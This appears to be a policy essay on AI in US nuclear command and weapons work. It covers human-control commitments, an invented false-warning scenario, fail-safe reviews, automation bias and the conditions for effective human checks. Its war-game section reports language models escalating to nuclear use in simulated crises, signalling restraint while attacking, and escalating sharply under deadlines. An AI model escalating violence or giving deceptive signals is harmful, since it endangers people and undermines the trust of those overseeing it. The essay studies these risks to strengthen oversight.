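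Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) described Congress's policy as the one Biden and Xi had agreed on, but the two leaders referred to making the decision, while Congress referred to carrying it out. Congress's policy is the only one of the four that could apply directly to the weapons laboratories, because an AI error that left a warhead less safe would arguably compromise a safeguard. In the same section, though, Congress encouraged using AI to model how weapons work, improve planning and protect early-warning networks.

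| Commitment | What people must control | Legal force | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French statement, July 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | Political promise | No known withdrawal |
| Framework under NSM-25, October 2024 | Much the same, for the US President's decisions | Binding on US agencies | Rescinded in June 2026 |
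| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise | No known withdrawal |
| Defence authorisation act, December 2024 | Carrying out the President's decisions | Statement of policy in law, with no penalty | In force |

The framework lapsed when NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25. The published text of NSPM-11 doesn't mention nuclear weapons, though the classified annex might. Section 1638 still stands because a memorandum can't repeal an act of Congress. NSPM-11 also didn't withdraw the United States from either international statement.

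The rescission therefore removed the clearest public rule requiring US agencies to keep people involved in informing nuclear decisions. The promise made with Britain and France still covers that work, but nobody can enforce it. The Pentagon may have its own rule. In June, MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* described a ban on removing people from nuclear decisions as already reflected in Pentagon policy.

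Congress doesn't appear to have added any provision on AI and nuclear use since. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* lists none in the defense authorization act for 2026, but it is a selective overview. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's bill for 2027 would ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon but would not ban it from choosing nuclear targets, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand has proposed.

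The House committee's bill would have the Pentagon extend its directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The change would bring the directive's rules closer to the work that shapes a commander's options.

### Designing weapons and deciding to use them

Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, argues that people should judge AI by what it is used for. In War on the Rocks, he wrote that AI can be "used virtuously" to design and build warheads, but that only the President may decide to use them. He was responding to public unease about reports that AI models had launched nuclear weapons in simulated war games.

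He is right that the two activities carry different risks. A design tool has no connection to a launch system, and engineers have months to check its work. Design does affect use in one way, because any new type of weapon NNSA builds gives a President another option, whether or not AI helped design it.

The distinction is weak because a lot of military work involves neither designing weapons nor deciding to use them. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks, focuses on this work in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*. She argues that AI already supports intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations, so it could influence how leaders interpret a warning, judge an enemy's intentions and compare responses. She doubts that people have meaningful control if they depend on an AI's assessment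 or have to use AI to keep up with events.

Outsiders can't tell how far the nuclear forces have adopted AI. The head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helps analyse large amounts of data. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quoted the remark in his July speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Scharre and Depp think that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" to other military uses of AI, such as general planning and intelligence analysis, although some work continues on protecting nuclear communications from hackers.

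These accounts are compatible, because Strategic Command could rely on AI to sort data every day without using it to identify incoming missiles. But sorted data can also end up in a President's briefing.

### A false warning, step by step

Suppose a rival country test-fires four missiles within its own territory, two days after announcing the test. US satellites detect the heat from the engines. The times and AI tools in this example are invented.

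| Minute | What the AI does | What people do |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Labels the launches as an attack on US missile bases | A warning officer accepts the label |
| 3 | Summarises recent intelligence, including troop movements but not the announcement of the test | An analyst approves the summary |
| 5 | Ranks three retaliatory strikes | A commander presents them to the President's advisers |
| 7 | Nothing | The President joins the call |
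| 14 | Nothing | Radar operators can see where the missiles are heading |
| 20 | Nothing | The President has a last chance to launch land-based missiles before an attack could destroy them |

By minute 7, the President may hear that the satellites, the intelligence and the planning staff all point to an attack, though only the satellites have provided direct evidence of one. The summarising tool received the label "attack" and searched for related facts, and the planning tool treated the label as correct.

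This case meets Brandon Williams's conditions, because no AI makes the decision and no warhead design tool is involved. The mistake happens between warhead design and the decision, so his distinction doesn't help anyone find it. A retaliatory strike would also satisfy the Biden–Xi statement, because a person would make the decision. It would satisfy the principle of positive human actions too, because people would carry out the order.

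It's less clear whether the process would satisfy the broader promise of 2022. People were certainly involved, since a person approved the AI's output at every stage. But the analyst who approved the summary had no reason to suspect that an announcement was missing, so it's doubtful that this approval amounted to control.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's account explains the danger better, but the President still has a real decision to make. The President could ask which evidence is independent, learn that radar will report at minute 14, and wait. That would leave six minutes before the last chance to launch the land-based missiles. Even if the President didn't launch them, submarines at sea could retaliate after an attack. The planning tool's most harmful flaw was that it didn't list waiting as an option.

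In November 1979, computers at the North American air defence headquarters showed a large Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Officers caught the error by checking the warning satellites and radars, which had detected no missiles.

Kimball warns that faster processing may endanger human oversight of both the decision and the plans behind it. In the example, if AI saves the staff four minutes, the President joins at minute 7 instead of minute 11 and has 13 minutes to decide instead of nine. But the radar evidence doesn't arrive any sooner, so a President who feels pressed to act as soon as the briefing ends will decide with less evidence than without AI.

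AI could also have prevented the mistake. Software that searches every recent missile-test announcement might find one that a tired analyst had overlooked. To know which of these tools it has, the government would need someone to test them before a crisis.

### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes periodic fail-safe reviews that are comprehensive and independent. Reviewers look for weaknesses in nuclear weapons and related systems that could allow accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Congress required a US review in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so a new review would have to cover many tools that didn't exist then.

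In the false-warning example, a review team could have:

1. traced each part of the President's briefing to its original source, and found that three apparently separate judgements depended on one satellite label
2. fed the software records of past missile tests, space launches and false alarms
3. removed the label "attack" from the summarising tool's instructions to see whether the summary changed
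4. checked that waiting for more evidence always appears among the options

Isabelle Williams argues that AI undermines some assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that a system behaves largely as its designers intended and that engineers can test it adequately. Conventional warning software can fail too, but it usually gives the same output for the same input. A language model may give a different summary if someone rewords the request, so reviewers would have to test many versions of each request.

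Updates are a harder problem because a review every five years would provide little information about a model that the military replaces every six months. The government could require a short retest after each replacement and save the full review for changes in how people use the tools.

Independent reviewers also need a right to information. DOE has refused some requests from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, even though the Board has a legal right of access. Warning systems are at least as secret as plutonium buildings, so their reviewers could face similar refusals. A law creating the reviews should therefore set out what happens when an agency refuses. For example, it could require the reviewers to tell the armed services committees within a week.

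Reviews in one country won't remove the danger from another country's false alarms, so the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry them out. Vaddi cited an earlier example of automation in nuclear command, the Perimeter system (also called Dead Hand), which the Soviet Union built so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Governments are unlikely to let rivals inspect such systems. They could more easily agree on a few rules, such as never treating an AI's output as confirmation of a warning that the same AI helped produce. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly argues that security agreements must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

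### Language models in war games

The reports that made people uneasy probably concern an experiment that Kenneth Payne of King's College London described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers in a fictional crisis. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

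On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, then chose a public signal and an action. The signal and action didn't have to match, so a model could signal restraint while attacking. The actions ranged from surrender and diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war. The simulation also included accidents, in which an action was more violent than the one the model had chosen.

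In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for military targets. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever surrendered or fully gave in to its opponent, though models sometimes reduced the violence.

Nuclear weapons were used in 20 of Payne's 21 games, or 95%. If the games were a random sample, the true rate under these rules would probably be above 76%, so the high figure isn't just luck. But it depends heavily on the rules. Payne placed two nuclear powers in an acute crisis and gave the models a long list of military actions. A different starting point might have led to far less nuclear use.

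In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues simulated eight countries over 14 turns, with the same language model controlling all of them. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in games that began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. All five tended to escalate conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and some entered arms races. Nuclear attacks occurred, but rarely. GPT-4-Base, a version that OpenAI hadn't trained to follow instructions or behave safely, was the most violent.

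Neither experiment predicts what a real command system would do. No government is known to let a language model act as its leader, and real leaders have advisers, allies and voters to consider. A model may also respond as if the exercise were fiction or a strategy game, and its errors there harm no one. The two experiments also can't establish ChinaTalk's description of AI systems in war games as "more trigger-happy than humans", because no people played the same games.

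Payne's results are more relevant to planning tools. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. A planning tool that behaved this way could pass months of testing without deadlines and then recommend much more violent options in a real crisis, which nearly always has a deadline. Testers should therefore run each scenario with and without time pressure. They should also check which options the tool leaves out, because the commander will see only the ones it lists.

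### How people respond to automated advice

Research on automation bias gives reasons to doubt that human commanders would always reject violent options favoured by a planning tool, as they would be expected to.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked 80 students to do simulated flight tasks, in which they kept a target in view while watching gauges for anything that needed a response. Half of the students also had a computer aid that alerted them to these events. The researchers told this group that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

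The researchers then had the aid stay silent during six events that showed clearly on the gauges. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of these events, compared with 59% for students who had it. The aid also gave some wrong instructions that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed about 65% of them.

Automation can still be worthwhile. Suppose people respond to every event that a tool reports and miss 41% of those it doesn't. If the tool fails to report 5% of events, they will miss about 2% overall (0.05 × 0.41), slightly less than the 3% that the unaided students missed. If it fails to report 10%, they will miss about 4% and would do better without it.

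However, the overall rate does not show which events people miss. When people use the tool, they miss only events that the software handles badly. At a nuclear site, these may be the unfamiliar accidents that worry safety engineers most.

The students weren't experts, and their task was much simpler than reviewing a nuclear safety analysis. But the same group of researchers found similar errors among professional airline pilots in a flight simulator, so expertise doesn't remove the problem. They also found that two-person crews did no better than individuals. Nuclear work often requires two people to approve an important step, but if both read the same screen, the second person may add little protection against a software error.

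In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who assessed NSPM-11, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a national-security task. Some were given advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were more likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. A short introductory course could therefore leave staff overconfident in AI, although the study compared people with different backgrounds and didn't test a course.

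### What an effective check requires

To catch an AI's mistake, a reviewer needs enough time, independent information, the skill to recognise the mistake and the authority to refuse the output. A reviewer who lacks any one of these may approve the output even if it is wrong.

Reviewers need enough time to redo the part of the work most likely to be wrong. Livermore's safety analysis for its plutonium buildings is 1,400 pages long, and at ten pages an hour, reading alone would take 140 hours, or three and a half working weeks. If a laboratory uses AI to write an analysis faster, it shouldn't shorten the review in proportion.

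Information is independent if the AI neither produced it nor relied on it. A second summary of the same documents isn't independent, but an original inspection record might be. In the false-warning example, radar was independent of the satellites, but the intelligence summary wasn't.

People lose skills they don't practise. The Senate committee's defence bill would have the Pentagon study how AI affects the retention of essential military skills, according to the Arms Control Association. The weapons laboratories have a similar concern. A scientist who was 25 at the time of the last US nuclear test would now be about 59. Younger designers have never compared their own predictions with a full detonation, and if AI takes over setting up simulations, they may also get less practice at noticing when a simulation looks wrong.

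People with the authority to refuse must be able to use it in practice. A reviewer may have the formal power to reject a document but know that doing so will delay a project that senior officials have promised to finish. NSPM-11 holds commanders accountable, but blaming a commander after a mistake doesn't help an analyst who wanted to prevent it but feared the consequences of objecting. Senator Adam Schiff's bill on military AI would address part of this problem by protecting staff who report safety concerns and letting them report anonymously, MeriTalk reported.

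An agency can measure how well its checks work by planting errors. If a reviewer finds 45 of 50 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 90%, and the true rate is probably between 78% and 97%. The planted errors must include omissions as well as wrong numbers, because a reviewer may be good at finding one kind but not the other.

### Three people with different jobs

The conditions apply differently to a person reviewing an AI-drafted safety analysis, an engineer choosing among AI-generated designs, and an officer receiving emergency alerts.

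| Condition | Safety reviewer | Design engineer | Emergency officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months | Months | Minutes |
| Independent information | The building and its records | Flight tests for a vehicle, but only partial experiments for a warhead's nuclear parts | A call to the site |
| Skill | Knowledge of past accidents and the particular building | Knowledge of the physics and of where the simulations are weak | Knowledge of the sites and of common false alarms |
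| Authority | Can ask for changes, though federal officials give final approval | Can reject a design, though laboratory directors answer for the warhead | Can dismiss an alert or pass it on |
| Main weakness | Accidents missing from the draft | Errors in the simulations | Incidents that trigger no alert |

The safety reviewer is in the best position to check the AI's work, because the building is there to inspect and there is usually time to do so. A manager should still withhold the AI's draft until the reviewer has independently listed possible accidents, and should record how often the reviewer asks for changes. If the reviewer approves 200 sections in a row without asking for a change, either the AI is extremely good or the reviews aren't working. The manager can find out which by planting errors in drafts and seeing whether the reviewer catches them.

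How well a design engineer can check a simulation depends on the part. A flight can reveal errors in a test vehicle like Aires Tide, but for the nuclear part of a warhead, an engineer with plenty of time, skill and authority can still lack the independent information to tell whether the simulation is right. Adding reviewers wouldn't solve this if they all rely on the same simulation. The laboratory would do more good by spending that money on another experiment.

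The emergency officer has the least time, but can often get independent information with one phone call. The software will miss some incidents, so the officer also needs other sources of reports, such as calls from local fire departments, and should check them even when the software has flagged nothing.

Long quiet periods also make it hard to stay alert. Airport security agencies address this by using software to insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage, then telling the screener that the image was a test. DOE could do the same with emergency alerts, as long as the system reveals each test before anyone sends out a team. DOE could also withhold the alert for an incident that a site has already reported, to see whether the officer notices the report without the alert.
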